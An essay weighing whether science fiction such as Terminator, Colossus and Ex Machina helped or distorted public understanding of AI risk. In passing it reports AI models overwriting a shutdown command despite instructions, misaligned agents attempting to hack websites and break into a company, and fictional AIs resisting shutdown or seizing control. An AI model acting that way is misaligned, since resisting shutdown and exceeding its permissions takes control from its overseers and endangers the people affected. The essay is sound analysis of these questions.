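# The case that science fiction usefully rehearsed AI risk

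## What the case claims and what it answers

In the early 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote a paper about machines that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Such a machine could design a better one, and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good (1966) found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." According to his note on the text, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he had given talks on the subject since October 1962 and finished a first draft in April 1963. Writers date the published paper to 1965 or 1966.

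His remark is an early statement, by a working scientist, of the now common view that stories about dangerous machines were useful before the machines existed. On this view, novelists and screenwriters described real problems early, their audiences got some practice in thinking about them, a few readers went on to work on them, and society was less surprised than it would have been otherwise. The view circulated widely in the autumn of 2026, when warnings from inside the AI companies led journalists to revisit old films. "Friends, we saw the movie," the presenter Scott Detrow told listeners in NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (2026). Critics reply that such films taught people the wrong things.

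### The danger in question

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause harm on a large scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. One worry is that a system running something like a national power grid could get out of control and people would be unable to switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that would all have to hold for a severe loss of control: systems are capable of undermining human control, they have a propensity to do so, and their setting gives them the opportunity.

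Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Most of the evidence came from artificial test settings, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. The case for fiction therefore rests on a disputed premise, that there is a real danger to rehearse. But the worst outcome doesn't have to be likely for rehearsal to be useful, just as fire drills are useful in schools that will probably never burn.

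Misalignment means that a system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Something similar happens with people. When call centres pay staff by the number of calls they close, some hang up on customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This behaviour wasn't sinister and little was at stake, but the stakes depend on what a system can reach. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about AI agents taking over the research that produces their successors, reports that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

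Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world would both do well to start by saving money and staying healthy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of such means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. By this reasoning, even an AI with a harmless goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue that goal while it is off. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of much research on scheming AI, describes an experiment in which models were asked to shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to.

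That is still far from showing that an AI would cause a catastrophe. Bakers and sailors both want money, but very few of them rob banks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that a catastrophe for humanity would badly set back many of the goals an AI might have, so the argument needs a further assumption, such as that the AI does not value human welfare for its own sake, or that its other goals outweigh the loss. *The Veto Variable* reports an objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that desires picked at random would only bias an agent toward particular choices, not guarantee that it makes them.

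Misalignment and instrumental convergence, combined with enough capability, lead to a goal-driven takeover, in which an AI seizes control because control serves its goal, not out of hatred or revenge. In the same way, a homeowner might drain a pond to build a patio without any ill will toward the frogs. The Singularity Institute, an early AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". Human survival requires scarce resources, and an AI might have other uses for them.

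*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, is a clear fictional case of this. Joseph Sargent filmed it in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. American scientists build a supercomputer to run the country's nuclear arsenal without human emotion. It detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two link up. According to CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), the machines are meant to bring peace and set about it by subjugating mankind.

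### The distortion charge

The distortion charge is that fiction has made people's beliefs about AI risk less accurate. The argument is that audiences want someone to fear, a motive they can follow and a fight the heroes can win. A badly specified objective offers none of these, so writers tend to supply a villain with human feelings and a weak spot. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a count in which 74 of 108 AI robots were humanoid, drawn from a sample of the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDb. A review by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, announced in the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), found that Western stories mostly show hyper-aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese ones more often show a friend or a tool. WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026)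 lists an example of a winnable fight, a 2021 animated film in which a quarrelsome family defeats the robot apocalypse with the help of its dog, the sight of which short-circuits the robots.

Counts of this kind show what was on the screen but don't measure what viewers came to believe. For that, the critics mostly rely on experience. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the group's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The journalist Kelsey Piper, in an interview quoted by the pseudonymous essayist skluug, complained that films in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture such robots when they hear about AI risk conclude that the subject is ridiculous.

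Piper complains that fiction makes a real danger look silly. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records nearly the opposite complaint from two speakers, who think a century of robot-takeover stories has conditioned the public to fear something that a rational assessment would not support. Both effects could occur, in different audiences. A defender has to show Piper that some stories conveyed the mechanism of the danger as well as the guns, and has to give the two speakers reasons to believe in the danger that don't depend on stories, such as the agent and its coin. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both take the danger very seriously, have also warned against reasoning from fiction.

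In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner explains why fiction keeps coming up by pointing to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever examples come easily to mind. There are very few historical examples of a new technology ending the world, so experts and laymen alike turn to invented ones. He adds that, according to the research he knows of, people do not process fiction and nonfiction in fundamentally different ways. Both critics and defenders can use that finding, because if a film can mislead people about as effectively as a news report can, it can also inform them.

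*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) takes roughly this position. It grants that some science fiction has contributed greatly to the understanding of AI and its risks, blames blockbusters for the idea of a malevolent AI uprising, and counts *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* among the subtler treatments. This distinction seems right, and it means that a verdict on science fiction as a whole won't be worth much. But it leaves open what kind of good the better stories did.

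### Four claims inside the defence

Defenders usually run four claims together, and the evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next.

Discovery is the claim that fiction stated the problems early. It is the easiest claim to check, because dates and texts can settle it. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, labels the whole period before 1950 "fictional portrayals only". Its entries include *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play in which a robot rebellion ends in human extinction, and Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots under a directive to make people happy take over large parts of the world. The label slightly overstates fiction's priority, since the same chronology includes an 1863 newspaper article in which Samuel Butler suggested that machines would one day supplant humans. Hindsight is a worse problem. The entry for *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about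 a program that spreads from computer to computer, describes the program as having "convergent instrumental subgoals" and making a "treacherous turn", phrases that theorists coined decades later. Someone who already knows the theory will find it in the novel, so checking what a reader in 1977 could have found there requires going back to the novel's own words.

The claim about understanding, that stories helped people reason about the danger, depends on what audiences learned from them. Even a story that states a problem perfectly may teach nobody anything. Matthew Yglesias, who has seen the first two *Terminator* films dozens of times, argues in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that the problem of aligning AI plays a major role in them. He also admits that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights.

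The NPR discussion includes both kinds of viewer. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, talked about the end of *Ex Machina*, where a robot uses a young man's trust to escape and leaves him locked in to die. His lesson was that nobody had known what the machine was thinking, and he applied this to the AI agents that had recently broken into the company Hugging Face while carrying out a task. Detrow's lesson from *The Terminator* was that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill you. This is closer to a plot summary than Brumfiel's point, which is a usable idea about opaque systems. Two journalists' responses prove nothing about the public. Good evidence would test what people can explain or predict after a story, and compare them with people who never encountered it.

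The recruitment claim, that fiction drew people into the work, rests on the workers' own accounts in memoirs, interviews and surveys. These accounts are useful but should be read with care. People like a good origin story, and someone who loved robot novels at twelve may have loved them because she was already the sort of person who goes into computing. The novels may equally have led her to build the machines as fast as possible. The number of safety researchers who grew up on science fiction means little without some idea of how many other people did too.

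The most ambitious claim, preparedness, is that stories made institutions or the public readier. Supporting it takes evidence of decisions, such as a rule, a budget or an emergency procedure that somebody can trace back to a story. Computer security has a famous candidate in the film *WarGames* (1983), which, according to WTOP News, led President Reagan to question his military leaders and the government to tighten its computer security. On AI, even the people the defenders cite are pessimistic. WTOP News quotes James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." He claims to have seen the danger early but concedes that his warning didn't make people readier. Javorsky, despite her reservations about the Terminator, offers the best short argument for the preparedness claim, "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine." Her argument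 makes imagination necessary, but it doesn't show that imagination is enough or that it had to come from novels and films.

### Coming first and making a difference

All of these except discovery raise a question about cause. A story's counterfactual influence is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. A neighbour who is the first to shout "fire" has saved nobody if the family had already left the house or slept through the shouting.

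Good's paper shows how hard this is to establish, even when the evidence looks promising. Directly after his remark about science fiction, he describes a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one, so he had clearly read science fiction and thought about it. But he may not have needed it. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing saying in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control", and Good himself writing of an "explosion" of machine design in 1959. The stories also hadn't made Good wary of building such a machine. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

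The order in which works appeared can mislead in other ways. A novelist and a scientist may both be responding to the same computers and Cold War, in which case the paper would have been the same without the novel. A later story can also matter more than an earlier paper. *Colossus* appeared fifteen years after Turing's prediction, but a film reaches people who will never read a lecture by Turing. Influence comes in degrees, so if a story introduced an idea ten years before someone would otherwise have had it, those ten years could matter a great deal, depending on when dangerous systems arrive.

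Critics need the same kind of evidence. To show that *The Terminator* distorted beliefs, they need some account of what people would have believed without it. If Drezner is right about the influence of vivid examples, a public that had never heard of Skynet, the films' murderous military computer, might have thought of Frankenstein's monster instead, or not thought about the subject at all.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote publicly that his former employers were gambling with people's lives. Some executives of the largest AI companies then echoed his caution and urged government oversight, CrimeReads reports, and during the year many people on social media compared AI to Skynet. These events are difficult for both sides to interpret, because the films may have made people readier to believe such a warning or may only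 have given them something to say about it.

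## The view that fiction gave society a rehearsal

Defenders of the old films would say that the public understood Coxon's warning because they had already met it in fiction. Most people have never read an AI safety paper, but many have seen a Terminator film. Rehearsal here means imagining a danger in advance so that people recognise it and respond better if it comes. People can recognise a danger without responding any better to it, and the defenders say more about recognition than about response.

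### Showing the future before it happens

The media scholar Richard Grusin uses the term "premediation" for the depiction of possible futures before they happen, so that they do not come as a shock. He developed the idea to explain news coverage and did not mean it as praise. In an interview with Saad Corrêa (2013), *From remediation to premediation*, he said that by the end of the 1990s live pictures had become the top priority in television news. On 11 September 2001, viewers therefore watched the attacks as they happened, with nothing to prepare them. Afterwards, Grusin argues, news organisations turned towards what might happen next, such as another terrorist attack, a pandemic or a financial crisis. Parikka's review of Grusin's 2010 book quotes its account of the purpose of premediation, which includes maintaining "a low level of fear in the present".

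Grusin (2010), in *Remediating 9/11*, describes premediation as keeping many possible futures in view, which affect people now whether or not they ever come about. He contrasts this with prediction, which treats the future as something that will settle into one definite state, so a forecaster picks an outcome and may be wrong. Grusin's blog post *Premature Inauguration* (2008) adds that premediation, strictly defined, shows people the future in the format in which they will later see the real thing. A weather forecast doesn't qualify, because a weather map looks nothing like the footage of flooded streets that follows it. CNN's John King met the condition when he went through possible results of the 2008 presidential election on the interactive map that viewers knew from the primaries, since the actual results would later appear in the same format.

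The political scientist Marieke de Goede applies Grusin's term to both "news media and cultural industries" in *Beyond risk* (2008), so it can cover science fiction as well as news. In this wider sense, decades of takeover stories amount to a large stock of possible futures. A defence computer turns on the people it was protecting, a spaceship's computer turns on its crew, and a robot charms her way out of a locked house. A viewer who has seen several of these stories, even without believing any particular one, can make some sense of a report that an AI model overwrote its own shutdown command, and an editor knows why the report might matter.

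This gives defenders a reply to critics who list everything the films got wrong. If premediation works by supplying many possibilities, a mistaken detail in one of them matters little. But if no scenario can count against the collection, none can count in its favour either, and defenders still have to explain why these futures are more useful to have in mind than an invasion from Mars. Most takeover films also fail Grusin's stricter test, since news coverage of a real takeover would probably not show metal skeletons marching over a battlefield.

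Grusin allows for good uses. In the same 2008 post he discusses a video that the campaign group MoveOn sent its supporters to get them to vote, a mock report from a future in which Barack Obama had lost the election. He thought it brilliant and risky, and doubted that anyone could ever tell whether it worked. He also counts Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* as premediation for a progressive cause. Stevenson (2008), in *Paranoia and Premediation*, reports that Grusin made a video himself about the fear that George W. Bush would declare an emergency to stay in office, to test whether exposing a scenario could help prevent it. Bush left on schedule, but that does not show whether the video had any effect. These examples matter most for AI because they show people depicting a future in order to stop it.

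### What Skynet wanted

Grusin's theory would apply to almost any frightening film. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), the essayist skluug argues more specifically that Terminator, the most famous takeover story, gets the central argument right. The essay reduces the serious case for concern to two premises: people may eventually create artificial intelligence more powerful than themselves, and that intelligence may not share their goals. Screenwriters rely on the same two premises, and skluug thinks this is why rogue AI makes a believable plot. An advocate who starts by telling an interested stranger that the danger is nothing like the film therefore discards an idea the stranger already has and makes him feel stupid.

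The usual reply is that Skynet hates people, whereas a real AI would harm them only because they were in its way. The podcaster Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky in 2018, dismissed the fear that machines would become "spontaneously malicious" as a cartoon that nobody serious believes in. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* likewise describes Skynet as malevolent and says that careful authors stress indifferent AI instead.

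So skluug went back to the dialogue. In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from the future, explains that the military had trusted a new network of defence computers to run everything. The network "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond. *Terminator 2* gives a longer account, in which Skynet takes over strategic defence, learns very fast and becomes self-aware. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," the friendly android says of its operators, and Skynet fights back. Neither speech mentions hatred. As skluug reads them, both describe instrumental convergence, because Skynet attacks people who can stop it. HAL, the computer in *2001*, turns on its crew for a similar reason, after they discuss disconnecting it, which it sees as a risk to the mission. Viewers who remember a machine calling humanity a plague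 may be thinking of *The Matrix*.

skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and the critics who call Skynet hateful have misremembered the film. But instrumental convergence starts from a goal, and neither speech identifies what Skynet was trying to achieve. A viewer could easily conclude, especially from the line about self-awareness, that it simply woke up and wanted to live, as a person would. The film shows an AI defending itself but doesn't explain why an AI with no fear of death would do so.

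Two other objections get shorter answers. The first is that the war between humans and machines in the films is roughly a fair fight, which a vastly more intelligent opponent would not allow. To skluug, this makes the real danger "worse than Terminator", which is not a reason to tell people to relax. The second comes from the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews, who drew on scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano when he wrote that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film. In one scenario, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano answered that he meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. With that correction, the scenario looks much more like the film.

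Matthew Yglesias takes up the argument in Slow Boring and supplies the missing goal. In his account, Skynet had some kind of instruction to eliminate threats and decided that everyone was one. That would be a case of perverse instantiation, which means following an instruction literally in a way its author would reject. Yglesias is inferring the instruction, since Reese doesn't mention one. He also notes that in the first film Skynet concludes by itself that humans are dangerous, while in the second they really are dangerous to it because they are trying to switch it off. There, Skynet fires at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

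Yglesias's most original point is about politics. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the catastrophe by destroying the research behind Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic. Armed forces won't give up a useful weapon after losing one laboratory if they fear their rivals, and a country that banned the research by itself would be disarming unilaterally. He compares this with William Gibson's novels, in which a special police force stops anyone from building such machines, and asks how any real government would set one up. The films give the public a reason why people might keep building a system they know is dangerous, which technical papers on misalignment usually don't.

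Yglesias writes out a sample conversation for parties. Asked whether his work is "like the Terminator", an AI safety researcher says that it basically is, then explains that he worries about a defence system that ends up treating humanity as the threat, not about androids with shotguns. Yglesias also argues that worried AI researchers should embrace the films because complacent ones find them annoying. That doesn't follow. The annoyance suggests that the films frighten people, but they can do so without helping anyone understand the problem. Yglesias is more careful about whether reaching a mass audience is valuable at all, conceding that this "is not obvious to me".

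### Why a story might do this better than a report

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* (2025), Max Harms tries to explain why fiction changes minds. Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who came to the subject partly through reading *Dune*. He published the piece on the day his own novel about China and advanced AI came out, so he had a book to sell, but his reasons are worth considering one at a time.

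The first is the conjunction fallacy. Two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). "An AI seizes control" must therefore be at least as likely as "an AI seizes control after a nervous engineer in Nevada reaches for the power switch". People often feel the opposite because detail sounds like knowledge, and good novels are full of it. Harms's second reason is that readers don't argue with a character as they would with an opponent. While writing his novel, he could try out the worldviews of several kinds of Chinese communist without feeling he had to refute them.

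The third advantage of fiction is that it holds attention. Harms says he has met many laypeople who finished *AI 2027*, a long narrative forecast of how advanced AI might arrive, but who would never have got through a technical paper half its length. Fiction also lets an author assume an answer to an inconvenient question. Researchers may disagree about whether current models seek power or only role-play seeking it, but a novelist can stipulate that one does and explore the consequences. Finally, people respond more to exciting or funny material than to statistics, and they pass it on.

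The list is weak as a case for rehearsal because a story that exploits the conjunction fallacy will persuade people of false things just as effectively as true ones. Harms calls all of his reasons dual-use, with the possible exception of the lowered defences. He once assured an important guest at a party that the Disney corporation did not own Disney World, which he had read in a science fiction novel and remembered as a surprising fact. He wants authors to make clear which parts they have invented, point out where they are unsure, and give readers experiences that leave them better at predicting the real world. A rehearsal needs something like this, since practising the wrong response can be worse than not practising at all. Harms also thinks that hardly any fiction yet reflects how present AI systems work, which suggests that much of the rehearsal so far has been for systems unlike those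 that now exist.

The economics writer Noah Smith defends science fiction against the charge that its warnings serve as blueprints. His *In defense of science fiction* answers the novelist Charles Stross, who complains that billionaires have mistaken dystopias for instruction manuals, and Tyler Austin Harper, a scholar of the genre. Smith admits that people sometimes take warnings this way. After Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* as a warning about bond trading, many fans asked him how to become bond traders. But Smith finds that Stross's examples are mostly Mars colonies, longer lives and virtual worlds, which fiction tends to present as good things. He thinks the rich people building AI plainly want something like the helpful robots of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*, and not HAL or Skynet.

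That would be a kind of rehearsal, with the builders as the audience. It is weak evidence, since wanting to avoid Skynet is much easier than knowing how. Most of Smith's essay concerns a separate question, whether fiction inspires useful inventions, but he also explains well why the political effect of stories is so hard to measure. He suggests that comparing places before and after a government began censoring books wouldn't isolate the books' effect, because governments censor in response to what their societies already believe.

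Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, and Claire Craig, who worked on scientific advice in the British government, make a more practical proposal in *Storylistening* (2021). They want government advisers to gather evidence from stories alongside evidence from science, and AI is one of their main cases. A widely known story can show officials what the public expects and fears, or how a situation looks from a position the officials don't occupy. It can also help them think about futures for which they have no data, though Dillon and Craig don't claim that it can show what will happen. On this view, a story's usefulness depends partly on how officials interpret it, so better advice about *The Terminator* could help a minister who has taken the wrong lesson from the film.

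### The wrong thing to say to an engineer

When skluug posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, readers objected that it ignored the audience. Machine learning engineers and policy staff tend to be practical, many were already sceptical, and they decide within a minute or so whether an idea deserves their time. One commenter argued that if you mention a film about a time-travelling assassin, they may conclude that you got your worry from the film. On this view, the public might enjoy the comparison, but it would put off the people whose help mattered most.

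The essay had called avoiding the comparison "fundamentally dishonest". In reply to comments, skluug withdrew the charge as too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another depends a lot on which features one has in mind. But skluug also argued that the right audience depends on how hard the problem is. Advocates need to win over specialists if a few companies and charities can make AI safe, but they need voters if it will take public money on the scale of green energy subsidies or the Apollo programme. Voters, in turn, need a version they can repeat to one another. Piper's preferred comparison, with the cigarette company Philip Morris, would not offend an engineer, but skluug doubted that it would help anyone picture what could go wrong.

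Other readers objected that the films put the danger in android bodies and spend most of their running time on humans beating robots in fights, which would teach an audience that robots are the problem and courage is the solution. The essay had hardly discussed this, and skluug accepted that it was its largest gap. But a reader who often explained AI risk to newcomers reported that comparing it to the films made the danger feel more real to them, and that they had no trouble setting the time travel aside. The same reader had repeated many of the usual complaints about Skynet before watching *Terminator 2* for the first time and finding that it wasn't so far off.

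All this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who already cared about the subject. One commenter proposed focus groups to find out which comparisons work on which audiences, which would have been more useful than further argument. Until someone runs them, only modest advice is sensible. If the audience brings up the film, a speaker can use the part that is right and say which part is wrong, as in Yglesias's party conversation. A speaker addressing engineers has little reason to bring it up first.

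### Sontag's objection

The American critic Susan Sontag raised an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate film. Her essay "The Imagination of Disaster", published in *Commentary* magazine in 1965 according to Visualising Peace's *The Imagination of Disaster* (2022), examined the science fiction films of the 1950s, made in the shadow of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She thought that people lived in fear of both endless banality and unimaginable terror. Slate (2013) quotes her as saying that the films relieved the boredom with dangers that had "last-minute happy endings", and that they also served to "normalize what is psychologically unbearable, thereby inuring us to it".

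Sontag argued that the threat is real, but too awful to think about for long. A film makes it possible to think about by turning it into a spectacle with a beginning and an end. After enough films, the thought no longer hurts, and viewers no longer feel pressure to do anything. She concluded that the films were "in complicity with the abhorrent" (quoted in McAreavey, 2021, *Media MA student reflects on media spectacle and crisis*) and that their imagery was "the emblem of an inadequate response" (quoted in The Other Journal, 2010). PopMatters' *The Imagination of Disaster 2.0* summarises her complaint as one about valid worries with formulaic conclusions.

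The last step of Sontag's argument is doubtful. Some people put off seeing a doctor because they can't bear to think about cancer, and a little familiarity would help them. Similarly, if someone finds nuclear war or a machine takeover too frightening to contemplate, a film that makes it bearable could help them start working on it. The critic J. M. Tyree recalls suspecting, as a teenager watching a great many bad horror films in Reagan's America, that disaster films might help to save people from themselves. Sontag's argument also depends on the happy ending, and some AI stories don't have one. *Ex Machina* ends with the young man still locked in. But she was describing a habit formed over many films, and one bleak ending may not break it.

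Grusin's theory seemed to support the defenders, but it is closer to Sontag's view. He first presented premediation in March 2003, just before the United States invaded Iraq. According to an interview quoted in the University of Maryland's *Richard A. Grusin, Premediation*, he argued that more than a year of coverage had made the war feel inevitable, so that its start would seem like nothing new and people would resist it less. Barreneche (2011), reviewing the book, adds that Grusin attributed this effect to the number of scenarios rather than to any single one. This is a problem for anyone who finds the large number of takeover stories reassuring. The evidence is uncertain, however, because some of Grusin's listeners had just taken part in the worldwide protests of 15 February 2003, so a year of coverage had evidently not yet silenced them.

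### Telling preparation from numbness

To tell whether science fiction prepared people or numbed them, researchers would have to compare what its audience does after a credible warning with what similar people who never saw the stories do. A prepared audience should act sooner or sacrifice more, while a numbed one should recognise the danger just as well but do less about it. Asking people whether they feel shocked won't settle the dispute, because either audience would be unsurprised to read that an AI system had escaped from a test.

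An experimenter could randomly assign people to watch either a takeover film or a film about something else, then show both groups a warning about an AI system a few weeks later. In each group, some people would see a well-documented incident and others a flimsy rumour. Everyone would then have a chance to make a small sacrifice in response, such as giving an hour or some money. Let r be the share of a group who act on the real warning, and f the share who act on the rumour. If takeover films prepare people, r − f should be larger in the group that watched one, and if the films numb people, r should be lower in that group. A film that merely frightens people would raise both r and f, and a researcher who counted only responses to the real warning would mistake this for preparation. The experiment would also need groups who watched many such films, because Sontag was writing about habit, and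 someone alarmed by a first film may feel nothing by the twentieth.

Yglesias, Harms and skluug report no test of this kind, and Sontag reasoned from the films. Grusin's post *Premediating Sandy* (2012) describes the nearest thing to a natural case. For days before Hurricane Sandy reached the US, the media called it a "Frankenstorm". A full day before the expected landfall, officials had closed subways, roads and schools, airlines had cancelled flights, and people had left their homes. So saturation coverage of a disaster doesn't always paralyse people. But the officials had meteorologists' forecasts and the authority to order closures, and might have done the same with less dramatic coverage.

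Grusin also points out that nobody was trying to prevent the hurricane. The coverage prepared people emotionally for something that was going to happen anyway. Opponents of the Iraq war did want to stop it, and he argues that a feeling of inevitability did the damage there. A machine takeover is like Iraq in this respect. If it would be permanent, being calm and well prepared when it happens is worth little, so a story has to make people readier to act while the outcome is still open.

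## The view that a story can teach as a thought experiment

A story can make people act sensibly only if they learn something true from it. It is puzzling how they could, since the author made up the events. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a novelette in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, polite robots arrive in a small town and protect people so thoroughly that they forbid almost everything. No such robots have ever existed, so someone who cites the story as evidence about robots seems to be relying on invented evidence.

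But scientists also reason from made-up cases. A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test a claim or draw out what follows from it. Galileo used one against the belief that heavier bodies fall faster. If that belief were true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. It can't do both, so the belief is wrong, and no physical experiment is needed to show it.

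The central question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* is where a thought experiment's new information comes from when there are no new observations. The philosopher John Norton answers that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, so the conclusion was already in the premises. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that people have a great deal of experience they have never put into words, and that an imagined case brings it out. Under either account, stories could teach too. A novelist could show readers what follows from assumptions they already hold, or remind them of something they half knew about how people and institutions behave.

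### Reasons to think that stories can teach

The philosopher Catherine Elgin compares artworks with laboratory experiments. Her main idea is exemplification, in which an object both has a feature and refers to it. Every painting is made of something viscous, but Jackson Pollock's drips and spatters exemplify that viscosity. A green colour card in a paint shop exemplifies its shade but not its length. Elgin argues that the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for differences in the speed of light in different directions and found none, also exemplifies the constancy of that speed. She counts thought experiments as scientific fictions.

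Williamson's story, like a laboratory experiment, keeps out other causes that could hide the effect being studied. Residents of a real care home may have to stay indoors because of safety rules, but also staff shortages, lawsuits and money, and it is hard to tell which of these harmed them. There are always enough of Williamson's robots, and they want nothing for themselves, so a reader can see what protection does on its own.

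The comparison with a laboratory is limited, however, because Michelson and Morley used real light, while Williamson had only his idea of a robot. A colour card helps a customer only if the paint in the tin matches it. Exemplification explains how a reader might notice a feature, but the reader still has to find out whether real machines have it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a work of literature can be a thought experiment. Nenad Miščević put literary fictions into a broader class, which he called "Imaginative Enactments in Thought", and denied that they were thought experiments proper. Davies (2024), in *Miščević On Thought Experiments*, replies that some literary fictions qualify under Miščević's own definition. Even so, people usually treat the two differently. A philosopher changes a detail of someone else's thought experiment to test it, but a reader who says that Williamson's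 hero should have had a better lawyer is only complaining about the plot. To use a story as a thought experiment, someone has to change its details as a test.

De Smedt and De Cruz argue in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (2015) that fiction can serve some purposes of a thought experiment better than philosophers' short cases do. They compare Nick Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation with Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), whose hero discovers that he lives in one. Bostrom calculates probabilities, while Galouye gets readers to wonder what the maker of a simulated world owes the people inside it, and whether a sadistic maker would count as their god.

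One of their reasons is that a good story absorbs its readers, which psychologists call transportation. Few people feel anything for the single worker on the track in the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. In an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, the last human survivors suspect that enemies are tracking them through one of their own ships, which may have 1,345 passengers aboard. Their leaders destroy the ship, the pursuit ends and 47,973 people live, but the president keeps the ship's name on her desk as a reminder. Viewers get some idea of what it would be like to make such a choice.

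Viewers also see the choice turn out to be right, because the writers ended the pursuit. In the original script, the pilots saw people inside the ship. The network objected, so the finished episode shows only ambiguous movement behind the portholes. That change made the moral problem easier, although nobody had learned anything about ethics between the script and the broadcast.

The other reason is that a novelist doesn't have to reach a verdict, while a philosopher writing a paper generally does. De Smedt and De Cruz cite an experiment in which people who had read fiction were afterwards less uncomfortable with uncertainty and open questions than people who had read nonfiction of similar length and difficulty. In a study of empathy, however, only readers absorbed in the story became more empathic, and the others became less so. These are reasons to expect some readers to become more open-minded,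 which helps with learning but isn't the same as having learned something.

### Dennett's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such stories intuition pumps, meaning imagined cases built to produce an intuitive judgment, which may be sound or misleading. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* traces the term to his 1980 reply to John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that his written answers pass for a native speaker's. The man understands none of it, so Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett thought the story produced the intuition without proving the conclusion.

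Dennett did not mean that such stories are worthless. Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon are intuition pumps too, and in *Intuition Pumps* he described the great ones as "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". *Science as Intuition Pump* (Williams and Barwich, 2025) argues that critics are mistaken when they take him to have dismissed intuition altogether. Dennett recommended "turning the knobs", or changing the details of a story one at a time to see whether the intuition survives. In Searle's Chinese room, one could put a thousand clerks in the room, or have the man learn the rulebook by heart and walk outside. If changing a detail changes the judgment, then the judgment depended partly on that detail, and someone should ask whether it should have.

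Even experts need to check whether the details of a story are swaying their judgment. In a study that De Smedt and De Cruz describe, professional philosophers judged several versions of the trolley problem. Those who first read about pushing or dropping a man in front of the trolley were more likely to treat all the versions as morally equivalent than those who first read about diverting it with a switch. Everyone read the same cases, so the order alone changed their answers. If this can happen to specialists reading a three-sentence story, a reader of a whole novel has many more details to check.

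### What the sceptics doubt

Jerome Stolnitz argued in "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992) that people who look for truths in literature find very little. The lesson of *Pride and Prejudice*, written down, is something like "pride and prejudice can keep two attractive people apart." People could know this without reading Jane Austen, and her novel doesn't prove it. The question is an old one, and Stolnitz starts with the Greek poet Hesiod, whose Muses admit to telling lies that seem like truth.

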